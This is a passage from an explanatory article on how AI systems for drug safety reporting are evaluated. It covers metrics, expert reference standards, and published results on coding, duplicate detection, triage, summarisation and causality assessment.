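
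The method also includes **structured case-level examination**, a systematic review of individual cases to supplement the statistics. CIOMS recommends this kind of review too, using the example of software that removes people's names from reports. If the software leaves in a full name that follows "Mr", users may stop trusting it even if its recall is excellent, because the mistake looks elementary. If it leaves in "AF", even an expert may be unable to tell whether the letters are a patient's initials or stand for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. CIOMS also suggests reading some of the correct results to see whether the system can solve difficult cases or only easy ones.

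Norén and colleagues apply their method to three tasks: finding reports about pregnancy, detecting duplicates and removing names. UMC has developed and tested a system for each task, with these results:

| System | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy search | 92% | 75% | UMC |
| Duplicate finder, drugs | 54% | 40–86%, depending on the test set | Barrett and colleagues |
| Duplicate finder, vaccines | 92% | 80–85%, depending on the test set | Barrett and colleagues |
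| Name removal | 55% | 87% | Meldau and colleagues |

UMC's *Pregnancy algorithm* describes a set of rules that finds pregnancy reports using only the structured fields. The developers used separate test sets for recall and precision. For recall, they left out everyone aged 45 or over and all males aged 18 or over, which raised the share of pregnancy reports to about 3% (253 of 7,874). The rules found 75% of these 253 reports, and 91% of those in the standard international electronic format. For precision, the developers ran the rules on 30,000 random reports and checked the 344 that were flagged, of which 316 were about pregnancy. Such high precision for such rare cases requires a specificity of about 99.9%.

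The age limit may have raised the measured recall slightly. The rules never flag a patient over 50, so they would miss a pregnant woman whose report mistakenly lists her age as 72, but the test set excluded such reports. When the developers read the missed reports, they found that most misses occurred because the database had not fully matched certain pregnancy terms to MedDRA. The next most common cause was that the pregnancy appeared only in the narrative. The database's operators can fix the matching without changing the rules, but the rules will keep missing pregnancies recorded only in the narrative.

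The duplicate finder's precision is uncertain because the doctor checked only 100 pairs for each version. The new program's precision on drug reports was 54% and the old program's was 41%, each with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the two ranges overlap. The evidence for better recall is stronger, since the new program did better on every set of drug reports. Recall varied from 40% to 86% across test sets, so a single figure can depend heavily on which set the developers choose.

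*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a name-removing language model on 5,042 randomly chosen narratives from the United Kingdom's reporting scheme. Only 71 of the narratives contained a name. The model wrongly removed 0.05% of the more than 263,000 words that were not names. Because names were so rare, these mistakes made up almost half of what it removed.

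The model also missed 24 of the 179 words or initials that belonged to names. An expert read the 13 narratives with missed names and judged that one patient could be identified directly and two indirectly. The leaks in the other ten, such as stray initials, were unlikely to identify anyone. After reviewing the text the model had removed by mistake, the expert estimated that about 1 narrative in 160 had lost clinically relevant information. These findings are more useful than the 87% recall figure to someone deciding whether to share the narratives.

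Norén and colleagues also show the value of setting performance targets according to how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose missing a case is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm. For a report with probability *p* of being a real case, the expected harm of leaving it unflagged is *k* × *p*, and the expected harm of flagging it is 1 − *p*. Flagging is better when *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If a miss is 50 times as bad, the system should flag every report with a probability above about 2%, provided its probability estimates are realistic.

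When Meldau and colleagues added hand-written rules to the name-removal model, recall rose only from 87% to 88%, while precision fell from 55% to 26% and the F1 score fell from 67% to 40%. The rules caught two or three more parts of names but wrongly removed more than 300 other words. Despite the lower F1 score, the rules are worth using, but only if leaking part of a name is at least 100 times as bad as losing an ordinary word. That may well be true for a surname, and the rules did catch one that the model had missed, but it probably isn't true for a pair of initials.

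### Who decides what the right answer is?

All these measures assume that the testers know the correct answers. In drug safety, these answers, called the reference standard, usually come from experts who do the task by hand. CIOMS recommends that the experts follow a written guideline, that several of them label at least some of the same reports, and that they do not know which model is being tested. Having two experts read every report makes the labels more reliable, but the same budget then covers only half as many reports.

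Companies may want to reuse the labels their staff assigned in the past, since these cost nothing extra. CIOMS advises them to check first that the old labels follow current definitions and to discard those that do not, because otherwise a system could be marked wrong for following the current definitions. Public reference sets exist for a few tasks, such as detecting signals, but some are out of date.

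For some tasks, more than one answer can be right. Several MedDRA terms may fit the same description, so CIOMS cautions against automatically counting a closely related term as an error. Organisations also differ in how sure they want to be before calling two reports duplicates, partly because only some have a person check each pair.

Summaries and translations have no single correct wording. Developers can count how many words a translation shares with an expert's version, but the Porto translation that lost the word "never" would score almost perfectly. Checking whether the key facts are preserved is more useful. Developers can also ask experts which of two versions they prefer, or have another language model grade the text. CIOMS regards human evaluation as the best standard and says a model used as a grader typically needs calibrating against human judgements.

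To measure how far experts agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two experts each label 90% of reports "irrelevant". Even if they chose which ones at random, they would agree on 82% of the reports (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

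In the duplicate study, a second member of the team labelled the same pairs as the doctor, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67. Barrett and colleagues considered this sufficient and used the doctor's labels for the results. A different doctor's labels might have given a somewhat different precision for the same 100 pairs.

Experts may also have had more information than the system. National centres confirmed some of the duplicates using details that are missing from the anonymised copies in VigiBase. Barrett and colleagues note that even a person working only from VigiBase could not recognise all of these pairs. Some of the software's misses are therefore due to missing data, and a better program would not fix them.

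### What expert disagreement means for a machine's score

Experts disagree most when judging cause. *Development of an automated assessment tool for MedWatch reports* (Han, Ball and colleagues, 2017), a study by researchers at the FDA and Stanford University, measured this disagreement. Three FDA safety evaluators, who had trained together to score consistently, each sorted the same 326 reports into seven categories, including "probable", "possible", "unlikely" and "unassessable". All three chose the same category for only 37.4% of the reports, although at least two agreed on 92.6%.

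The researchers then combined the main categories into two groups, one for reports in which the drug was at least a possible cause and one for reports in which it was an unlikely cause or its role could not be determined. With these two groups, all three evaluators agreed on 61% of the reports. The researchers had chosen the reports for convenience, so the figure may not hold for the FDA's database as a whole. Wu and colleagues still cited it in 2026, and they named the subjectivity of experts' judgements and the lack of good benchmarks as obstacles to validating AI for this task.

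All three evaluators agreed on 61% of reports, which does not mean that each evaluator is right only 61% of the time. If they split two to one on the other 39%, two evaluators would on average agree on about 74% of reports, made up of all the unanimous ones and a third of the rest. Since roughly half the reports fell into each of the two categories, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. That gives a kappa of about 0.5, lower than in the duplicate study.

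An AI system that judged exactly like a trained evaluator would agree with any other evaluator on only about three-quarters of the reports. If a company claims its system agrees with a single expert 95% of the time, the test reports may have been unusually easy, or the system may have learned that expert's habits of judgment.

Han and colleagues used the majority's verdict as the reference standard and brought in a fourth evaluator when all three evaluators disagreed. This gives every report a single reference answer but doesn't show which answers were disputed. A machine that matches 80% of the reference answers could be right on every unanimous report and only half of the disputed ones, or right on every disputed report and wrong on a third of the unanimous ones. The second case is far more worrying because the errors are on reports that all three experts agreed about. Testers can tell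 the two cases apart by keeping the individual votes and scoring unanimous and disputed reports separately.

Researchers can also score human evaluators the way they score the AI, by comparing each evaluator with the verdict of the others. They have to leave the evaluator's own vote out of that verdict, because including it would raise the evaluator's score but not the AI's.

Even a unanimous verdict is only an opinion about what caused the reaction. If all three evaluators miss an interaction between two drugs and the machine identifies it, the machine's answer will be scored as an error. CIOMS recognises this difficulty for systems meant to help experts do better than they could alone, since the experts' unaided answers can't be the standard for judging that improvement. New medicines make the problem worse because they can cause rare reactions that no existing benchmark includes, as Wu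 and colleagues note.

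## How accurate is AI at routine report processing?

Two FDA drug safety scientists, Ball and Dal Pan (2022), concluded in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* that AI could not process safety reports without human review. They argued that full automation would require an F1 score close to 1.0, with the exact threshold depending on the harm an error could do. The published systems fell well short. In one company's study, F1 scores ranged from 0.36 for finding the sentence that described the reaction to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation. A program that judged seriousness scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

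Those systems predate today's large language models. In August 2026, Ball returned to the question with three FDA colleagues in Wu et al., which sorts tasks by how "computable" they are.

### Which tasks suit automation?

A task is computable when its inputs, steps and quality tests are explicit. Checking a report for the four minimum elements comes close to meeting this standard, but judging whether a drug caused the reported event does not.

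Most tasks fall in between. Wu and colleagues suggest asking how standardised the inputs are, how easily someone can verify the output, how much the task relies on clinical judgement, how much error is acceptable, and what a false alarm or a miss would mean for the regulator. They do not weight these factors, so two departments could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same task. They also recommend breaking the work into steps, choosing a level of automation for each, and introducing the automation in stages.

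Software can be inaccurate even at computable tasks. Duplicate detection is one of the paper's main examples of such a task, yet almost half of the pairs of drug reports that VigiBase's new program flags are false alarms. The advantage of a computable task is that people can count the errors and trace where they arose.

### Extracting facts

Extraction software labels the words in a narrative that state facts. In the Porto email, it should label the yellow skin as a reaction, the tablet and the antibiotic as drugs, and "three weeks ago" as a start date. A small model typically labels every word, for example as "drug", "reaction" or "neither". A large language model follows written instructions and produces a list of the facts.

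Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pilot. They used about 800 FDA drug reports and an existing set of vaccine reports, in which people had already marked the safety concepts. The small model was BioBERT, a language model whose developers had trained it on biomedical papers. The team trained it further on 80% of the reports and tested it on the other 20%, or about 160 of the drug reports. Llama-4, a general model, processed the same test reports with instructions but no task-specific training. The F1 scores were:

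| Test reports | BioBERT, trained for the task | Llama-4, instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Vaccines | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The scoring behind BioBERT's F1 of 0.54 took account of exactly where each phrase began and ended, so the score doesn't mean that the model got almost half of the facts wrong. Suppose an expert marks four phrases in a report, and the model finds all four but leaves the word "severe" out of two of them. Under strict matching, each shortened phrase counts as both a false alarm and a miss, so F1 is 0.5. Under relaxed matching, where any overlap counts, F1 is 1.0. In practice, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on vaccine reports scored 0.70 with strict matching and 0.81 with relaxed matching, according to *Identifying Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Text Using Fine-Tuned Clinical Language Models* (2025).

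Strict scoring probably favoured BioBERT, which was trained on hundreds of annotated reports and could learn whether the annotators usually included words like "severe", while Llama-4 had to guess. Many of Llama-4's phrases started or ended in the wrong place, and it invented some of the numbers giving their positions in the text. These faults matter to a regulator who wants to trace every fact to its source, but less to someone who only wants to know which reaction occurred. Developers may be able to avoid invented positions by having the model copy each phrase and ordinary software locate it. Llama-4 also confused the labels, which is more serious.

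The pilot does not show how Llama-4 would perform with examples or training, or how the stronger models of 2026 would compare. Wu and colleagues present the result as an illustration and plan to publish the details separately.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test that produced the opposite ranking. GPT-4, with prompts designed to correct errors, reached an F1 of 0.921 at marking reactions and beat versions of Llama and DeepSeek that had been trained for the task. The texts and scoring differed from the FDA's, so 0.921 can't be compared directly with 0.54. But the result shows that training doesn't always beat prompting, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

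Some apparent AI errors are mistakes in the reference standard. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026), a model extracted data from radiotherapy notes and matched 83.8% of the values in the routine records. People who checked those records by hand found that about 7.5% of the values were wrong. The model may therefore have been right in some of the cases where its output differed from the records.

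### Coding reactions and drugs

MedDRA has five levels. In version 26.1, the lowest level contains 87,592 terms, which are grouped under 26,180 "preferred terms". Above these are 1,855 high-level terms and two broader levels, according to *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*. Even trained people don't always agree on where a reaction belongs. In that study, two coders assigned vaccine reactions to high-level terms with an agreement (kappa) of 0.85.

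A language model that has to recall codes from memory often gets them wrong, so most coding systems search the dictionary first and let the model choose from the results. ALIGN, a system developed at AstraZeneca, adds further checks. As Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN*, explain, it works in three steps:

1. It collects candidate codes from a search by meaning, a search by keyword and the language model's own suggestions.
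2. It retrieves the official description of each candidate, and the model discards those that do not fit the original term.
3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about the remaining codes, with "none of the above" as an option. The probabilities it gives to the options show how uncertain it is, and the system can send the most uncertain cases to a person.

Wu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 87–90% for ALIGN in MedDRA coding. The figure is correct, but the test was easier than coding a safety report. It used medical histories from 22 trials in rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, and the entries were already worded as MedDRA preferred terms. ALIGN only had to name the high-level term for each, a link already in MedDRA's hierarchy. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether ALIGN could turn "her eyes have gone yellow" into the right lowest-level term. A simpler system that searched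 the dictionary and let the model choose did just as well.

Drug coding was a harder test. Seedat and colleagues used the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which groups medicines by the part of the body they act on, their use and their chemistry. One medicine can have several codes. Acetylcysteine, for example, has three, depending on why and how the patient takes it. The table shows accuracy at the most detailed level tested, with the range covering the two diseases:

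| Method | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 49–50% | 72–75% |
| Search, then choose | 65–66% | 69% |
| ALIGN | 72–73% | 78–81% |

Changing the model made a large difference. GPT-4o with instructions alone did about as well as GPT-4o-mini with all of ALIGN's checks, although the checks still helped GPT-4o. This is another reason to be careful about applying old results to current models.

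With GPT-4o-mini, ALIGN coded 86–89% of common medicines correctly but only 70–73% of uncommon ones. This is a concern for drug safety because newly approved medicines are uncommon in past data and especially important to monitor. The reference standard may be part of the problem. The trials' human coders gave Anovlar, a contraceptive, three different codes in one study, and the researchers treated the most frequent code for each medicine as correct.

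Sending the most uncertain 30% of drug codes to people raised accuracy to about 90%, assuming people always code correctly. On that assumption, the remaining errors, about 10% of all codes, would all be among the 70% that nobody checked, so about one in seven unchecked codes (10 ÷ 70) would still be wrong.

### Finding duplicates

Duplicate detection is a well-defined task. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, FDA researchers Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) count reports as duplicates only if they match on patient, event, product and point in time, so a second reaction in the same patient months later is a separate case.

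Simple programs look for exact matches, so one wrong date can make them miss a duplicate. The program that Barrett and colleagues built for VigiBase uses probabilities instead. It first skips pairs of reports that do not share at least one drug and one broad type of reaction. For each remaining pair, it compares how likely the similarities would be if both reports described the same case with how likely they would be if the reports were unrelated.

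Suppose a share *p* of all reports mention a certain drug. Two unrelated reports will both mention it with a probability of *p*², while two reports of the same case will both mention it with a probability close to *p*. The evidence from the match is therefore:

*p* ÷ *p*² = 1/*p*

If the drug appears in 1 report in 100, a match on it multiplies the odds that two reports are duplicates by about 100. If it appears in 1 in 100,000, a match multiplies them by about 100,000. The program combines this with evidence from age, sex, reactions and dates, including dates it finds in the narrative. Conflicting details lower the odds, while missing details don't change them.

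The formula helps explain why the older program failed in two African countries. The program used worldwide reporting rates even when the reports came from a single country. Suppose a malaria drug appears in 1 report in 1,000 worldwide but in 1 in 10 in one country. A match on that drug in that country should count for a factor of 10, but the old program would use 1,000 and flag different patients on a common treatment as the same person. The new program uses each country's own rates. In one of the two countries, it flagged 409 pairs, while the old program flagged 42,933. The doctor checked 15 of the new program's pairs from each country and found 6 real duplicates in that country and 13 in the other.

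The FDA's program also uses the narrative. In *Increased Confidence in Deduplication of Drug Safety Reports with Natural Language Processing* (2022), Kreimeyer, Dang and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA describe a six-month, FDA-funded trial that ended in April 2021. Safety reviewers uploaded files of reports from their ordinary work, and the program suggested groups of duplicates. Reviewers returned their own verdicts on 26 files. Average recall was 71% and average precision 67%, but the program was almost perfect on two files and poor on several others. Precision dropped sharply on files of more than 800 reports.

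The FDA program's precision was higher than the 54% for drug reports in VigiBase, but the tasks were different. Each FDA file contained reports that reviewers had selected for a particular safety question, and the median file had 281 reports, or about 39,000 pairs. Duplicates are far more common in such files than among random pairs from a global database. The reviewers could also see the program's suggestions when they recorded their verdicts, which may have increased agreement. No verdicts were returned for the five largest files.

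One of the researchers examined the false alarms in the eight files with the worst results. Most were pairs of reports with an obvious conflict, such as a different sex, age or date. Reviewers asked for a rule to hide any pair with different dates of birth or countries. This would reduce false alarms but also hide real duplicates in which someone had mistyped the date of birth.

Wu and colleagues cite this trial in crediting such tools with cutting manual work by up to 60%. However, Kreimeyer and colleagues asked the reviewers about time saved instead of timing them, and the answers varied widely. Most of the reviewers' comments were still favourable, and they expected to use the program again.

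The FDA has since worked on a version that covers its whole drug database. The US health department's AI inventory entry, *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, lists that version under "Implementation and Assessment", with no implementation date. The entry is undated, so the work may have progressed since then. The public data still contained duplicates after the agency launched AEMS in March 2026, according to The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*.

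Duplicate reports are especially hard to detect in vaccination campaigns because many people of similar age receive the same product on the same day. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Leveraging free text information to detect duplicates* describes a program for COVID-19 vaccine reports that found 784 of 1,070 duplicate pairs (73%) and raised no false alarms among 515,945 other pairs. By the 3/*n* rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 in a million. In a database of 1 million reports, which has about 500 billion pairs, that rate would produce around 3 million false alarms.

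### Triage

Older triage programs count words. *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization* (Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues, 2023) describes one from the Dutch centre Lareb, which combined structured fields with words that were more common in one group of reports than the other, and added signal words that its assessors considered important. Newer programs start with a language model that already handles ordinary sentences and is then trained on past decisions.

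The Swedish Medical Products Agency tested both kinds. Some reporters fail to mark a serious reaction as serious, and the agency wanted to find those reports early. Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023), in *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, adapted a Swedish language model to the agency's old reports and trained it on about 15,000 newer ones. It used only the narrative and the reaction terms. Two experienced assessors then judged 200 reports from the same information. The agency's database classed 93 of these as serious:

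| | Serious reports found | Serious reports missed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 72 | 21 | 76% | 0.77 |
| Assessor 2 | 69 | 24 | 81% | 0.78 |
| Language model | 61 | 32 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Word-count model | 51 | 42 | 79% | 0.65 |

The paper calls the language model's performance "close to human-level", which is fair if F1 is the measure. But the model missed 32 serious reports, at least a third more than either assessor. Its F1 score was still close to theirs because it raised fewer false alarms, which matter less in triage than missed reports. The sample is small, so chance may explain part of the gap with the assessors. The model's recall is better established, because it again found 66% of the serious reports in a later test on 3,443 new ones.

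Some of these misses may not be real errors. The agency never downgrades a report that arrives marked as serious, even if nothing in the text supports the label, and neither the assessors nor the model could recognise such a report from its text. The published scores also combine all serious reports, so they don't show how often the model finds those that arrive wrongly marked as non-serious, which it was built to find.

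Large language models can find more cases, but with many false alarms. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (2025), a review, describes a test on hospital records with recall of about 95%, specificity of about 94% and precision of only about 15%. Those figures imply that about 1% of the hospital visits involved the side effects being searched for. The review recommends using the output for triage, not as a final label.

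### Summarising narratives

A language model can summarise one or more narratives, following instructions on what to include. Developers can require fixed headings, such as drug, reaction, timing and other possible causes, and can link each statement to its source passage. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which summaries of medical texts did well on automatic scores and in doctors' reviews. They give no error rate for summaries of safety reports, but they warn that a fluent summary can leave out important details or overstate the evidence that a drug caused a reaction.

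If a summary of the Porto case adds that the patient drank heavily, a reviewer who doubts this can search the email and find no mention of alcohol. But if the summary leaves out the antibiotic, it still reads as a complete account of a woman who took a new tablet, developed liver injury and recovered after stopping it. The reviewer has no reason to look for a second drug, and the case against the tablet appears stronger than it is.

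A reviewer can check a summary for additions by comparing each statement with the source, but checking for omissions requires reading the whole source and deciding which of the missing facts matter. That uses up most of the time the summary was supposed to save. Omissions are also hard for software to detect. A guardrail can catch an invented drug name, but if it flagged every fact that appears only in the source, almost all the alarms would be false, because a summary is meant to leave things out.

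It is more practical to have the software check only that every drug in the narrative also appears in the summary. This would catch the missing antibiotic, but not a missing mention of previous jaundice, unless someone had also added medical history to the list of required items.

Which facts matter also depends on the question. The patient's travel history may be irrelevant to a review of dosage but crucial if hepatitis is another possible cause of the reaction. Developers can test for omissions by having experts list the key facts in each case before they see the summary. They should then measure how many summaries are complete, as well as how many facts are retained. If each case has 10 key facts and the model keeps each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of summaries will be complete (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

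### Does the 2022 verdict still hold?

The biggest change since 2022 is that one general model can now attempt most of these tasks without a separate set of labelled reports for each. Duplicate detection has also improved. Wu and colleagues consider several routine steps good candidates for automation, but still want people to make the final decisions. Ball is an author of both papers, so their agreement on this point is not independent confirmation.

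The evidence on accuracy has changed less than the technology. Ball and Dal Pan wrote in 2022 that researchers lacked large, shared sets of reports labelled by experts. In *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (2026), Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues reviewed 49 papers published up to October 2025, 33 of them about medicines already on sale, and found that few systems had been tested on data from outside the original project. Many of the available scores also come from models that stronger ones have since replaced, so they may underestimate current systems.

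Requiring an F1 score near 1.0 is questionable because experienced people would fail too. The two Swedish assessors scored 0.77 and 0.78 against their own agency's labels. Ball and Dal Pan also proposed a more useful test, in which experts read the system's errors. If the errors show no obvious pattern and resemble disagreements between experts, the system may be a candidate for full automation. ALIGN's drug coding would fail this test because its errors are concentrated among uncommon medicines, and VigiBase's old duplicate finder would fail because of its false alarms in the two African countries.

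## Can AI judge whether a drug caused the reaction?

A reviewer can check an extracted date against the doctor's email, but no document states what caused the Porto patient's liver injury, so the assessor has to infer the cause from incomplete evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) explains that causality assessment at the FDA still depends mainly on expert judgement and "global introspection", which means weighing all the evidence together without a fixed formula.

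### What an assessor weighs

An assessor usually starts with timing, because a drug cannot cause a reaction that began before the patient took it. The Porto patient's skin turned yellow about three weeks after her first blood-pressure tablet, which is a plausible delay for a liver injury caused by a drug.

The next question is what happened when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) or took it again (rechallenge). The woman recovered after she stopped the tablet, which is evidence that it caused her liver injury, although some liver injuries heal by themselves. A second injury after restarting the tablet would be much stronger evidence, but few doctors would take that risk. Reports of a positive rechallenge, in which the reaction returns, are therefore rare. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality Assessment* (Ha, Kim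 and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 of the FDA's 1,484,350 drug cases from 2024, or 0.4%.

The assessor also looks for other causes, such as the antibiotic, viral hepatitis, gallstones or alcohol. Finally, the assessor suspects the drug more if it or a closely related one is known to damage the liver. The absence of such knowledge means little for a new drug, because safety reports exist partly to reveal reactions that nobody has seen before.

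### Two scales, applied to one case

The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and Uppsala Monitoring Centre, gives names to the possible verdicts but leaves the weighing to the assessor. It has six categories:

| Category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement after stopping the drug and, where needed, a positive rechallenge |
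| Probable/likely | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, improvement after stopping the drug |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional/unclassified | The assessor needs more data and may still get them |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

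For the Porto patient, the tablet and the antibiotic are each a "possible" cause because the other could also explain the injury.

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses points instead. It has ten questions, and an "unknown" answer scores 0. Suppose that the antibiotic's labelling lists liver injury, the tablet's does not, and the jaundice began a few days after the last dose of the antibiotic. The scores are:

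| Question | Yes | No | Tablet | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the reaction begin after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could another cause explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
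| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **3** | **3** |

A total of 0 or less means "doubtful", 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "definite". Both drugs are therefore "possible", and the scale does not help the assessor choose between them.

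The example also shows how much one earlier error can change the result. If a summary leaves out the antibiotic, the tablet's score on question 5 changes from −1 to +2, and its total rises to 6, which is "probable". If someone misdates the jaundice to the day before the first tablet, question 2 scores −1, and the total falls to 0, which is "doubtful".

### Can a model follow the procedure?

Research on using AI to judge whether a drug caused a reaction is recent. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, a planned review of the subject, reports that a search found no earlier review. Its findings are expected to be submitted by the end of December 2026.

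*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first experiments on this question. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro 150 US reports of inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it after COVID-19 vaccination. The models had to follow the WHO's procedure for vaccines, a flowchart of questions that ends in one of four verdicts. One human expert supplied the reference answers, and another assessed the cases without seeing those answers. Two of the researchers worked for GSK, a vaccine manufacturer.

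The two humans agreed on a median of 94% of cases per question. GPT-3.5 agreed with the reference expert on 71% and Gemini on 53%. GPT-3.5 followed the whole procedure and gave answers like the expert's in only 34% of cases, and Gemini did so in 7%.

In many of the errors, Gemini's verdict contradicted its own answers. In 65 cases, it answered that the timing was plausible. That answer should have ended the procedure with the verdict "consistent with causal association", but Gemini gave a different verdict. Developers can prevent this type of error by having the model answer the questions and using ordinary software to apply the flowchart.

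GPT-3.5 wrongly denied or played down published evidence linking the drug to the reaction in 6.7% of cases, and Gemini did so in 13.3%. Both models sometimes cited articles that do not exist. In 12% of cases, GPT-3.5 either asked for more information about other causes or overlooked a risk factor that was already in the report. GPT-3.5 also did worse on longer reports, although even these were short. The median event description was 361 characters long in the cases where it failed and 225 in those where it succeeded.

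Both models are now old. A follow-up by the same research group, *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether training on medical text would help. The researchers gave three small biomedical models 150 reports, 140 of them from the FDA's drug database. The best combination of model, instructions and scale matched the experts' Naranjo category in 63.3% of cases. With the other scale, the same model matched the experts in only 23.3%. The paper calls that scale WHO-UMC but describes the WHO's vaccine procedure, so a poor fit with drug reports may explain part of the drop.

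### Clear cases and borderline cases

A study by Ha and colleagues, published in July 2026 and funded by South Korea's national research foundation, tested newer general models using the WHO-UMC categories. It covered 337 drug-reaction pairs from 55 FDA cases. Three experts judged each pair independently, and their majority verdict was the reference standard. The models were the standard and mini versions of GPT-5.4 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. The researchers tried six styles of instruction with each model and ran each combination five times.

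Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. It chose the experts' category for 80% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. GPT-5.4 managed 69% and a kappa of 0.50. The style of instruction made only a modest difference. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash varied widely by category:

| Experts' verdict | Pairs | Share the model also put in this category | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92% | 0.79 |
| Probable/likely | 87 | 79% | 0.79 |
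| Possible | 39 | 28% | 0.29 |
| Unlikely | 205 | 91% | 0.90 |

Of the pairs that the experts considered "possible", the model labelled 32% "probable" and 41% "unlikely". Ha and colleagues suggest using such models for initial triage and sending the cases that a model labels "possible" to experts for careful review. But nearly three-quarters of the experts' "possible" pairs would miss that review. The ones labelled "unlikely" are more worrying, because a later reader may set them aside.

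The test was also easier than ordinary work in some respects. Ha and colleagues chose only cases with complete start and end dates for every drug, and they gave the models structured fields instead of narratives. But they included more cases with many drugs than a random sample would contain.

The models' verdicts were fairly consistent across the five runs, with a kappa of up to 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Consistency does not mean the verdicts were accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

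### Tuning a model against the experts' answers

In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) tried to improve GPT-5.2 by adjusting its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Three master's students and a doctor from the drug company Novo Nordisk had scored 723 FDA cases on the Naranjo scale. Some of the researchers worked for Novo Nordisk or Pfizer, but the study had no outside funding.

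To tune the model, the team needed a single number that measured how well it had done on a case. Their best-performing metric was:

score = sum over questions of H × (similarity − penalty)

The similarity compares the meaning of the model's written reasoning with the experts'. The penalty is 0 if they gave the question the same number of points and 1 if they did not. The weight H, called entropy, measures how much the experts' answers varied from case to case:

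H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of cases that received each possible number of points. If the experts always gave the same answer to a question, H is 0 and the question is not counted. Question 5, on other causes, had the highest weight (0.75), followed by question 10, on objective evidence (0.45).

A search program then chose temperatures that looked likely to raise the score. On a sample of 100 cases, agreement with the experts' final category rose from 45% at a temperature of 0 to 72% after tuning.

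A department could not expect the same gain. The metric includes the experts' answers, so a department could use it to choose a temperature only for cases that experts had already assessed. The team measured the improvement on the same 100 cases it had used for tuning. It found no temperature that worked better in general, and the search left 45 of the 100 cases at a temperature near 0, the original setting. If those cases gained nothing, the whole improvement came from the other 55.

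The experts gave 0 points for timing in 99% of the 723 cases because the treatment dates were missing. Before tuning, GPT-5.2 often gave the full 2 points because it inferred that the timing was plausible. In 247 cases, it gave no point for objective evidence where the experts gave one. The first error raises the total score and the second lowers it, so the model can choose the correct category even when it gets both answers wrong. Across all the cases, its total scores had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.08).

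### Do retrieval and multiple agents help?

A language model that relies only on its training data may lack a drug's current labelling information. Retrieval addresses this by finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's instructions. The documents can also include, as worked examples, similar cases that experts have already scored. Dividing the work among several agents gives each one a narrower task and produces intermediate results that a person can inspect.

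Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, combined the two ideas. MARCA has four agents, which run on Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.2:

- The literature agent searches PubMed, a database of medical articles, and summarises up to three results.
- The labelling agent checks whether the drug's FDA labelling lists the reaction.
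- The evidence agent decides whether the reaction is a sign that others can observe, such as jaundice, or a symptom that only the patient can feel, such as nausea.
- The clinical agent combines the case details with the literature summary and writes an assessment.

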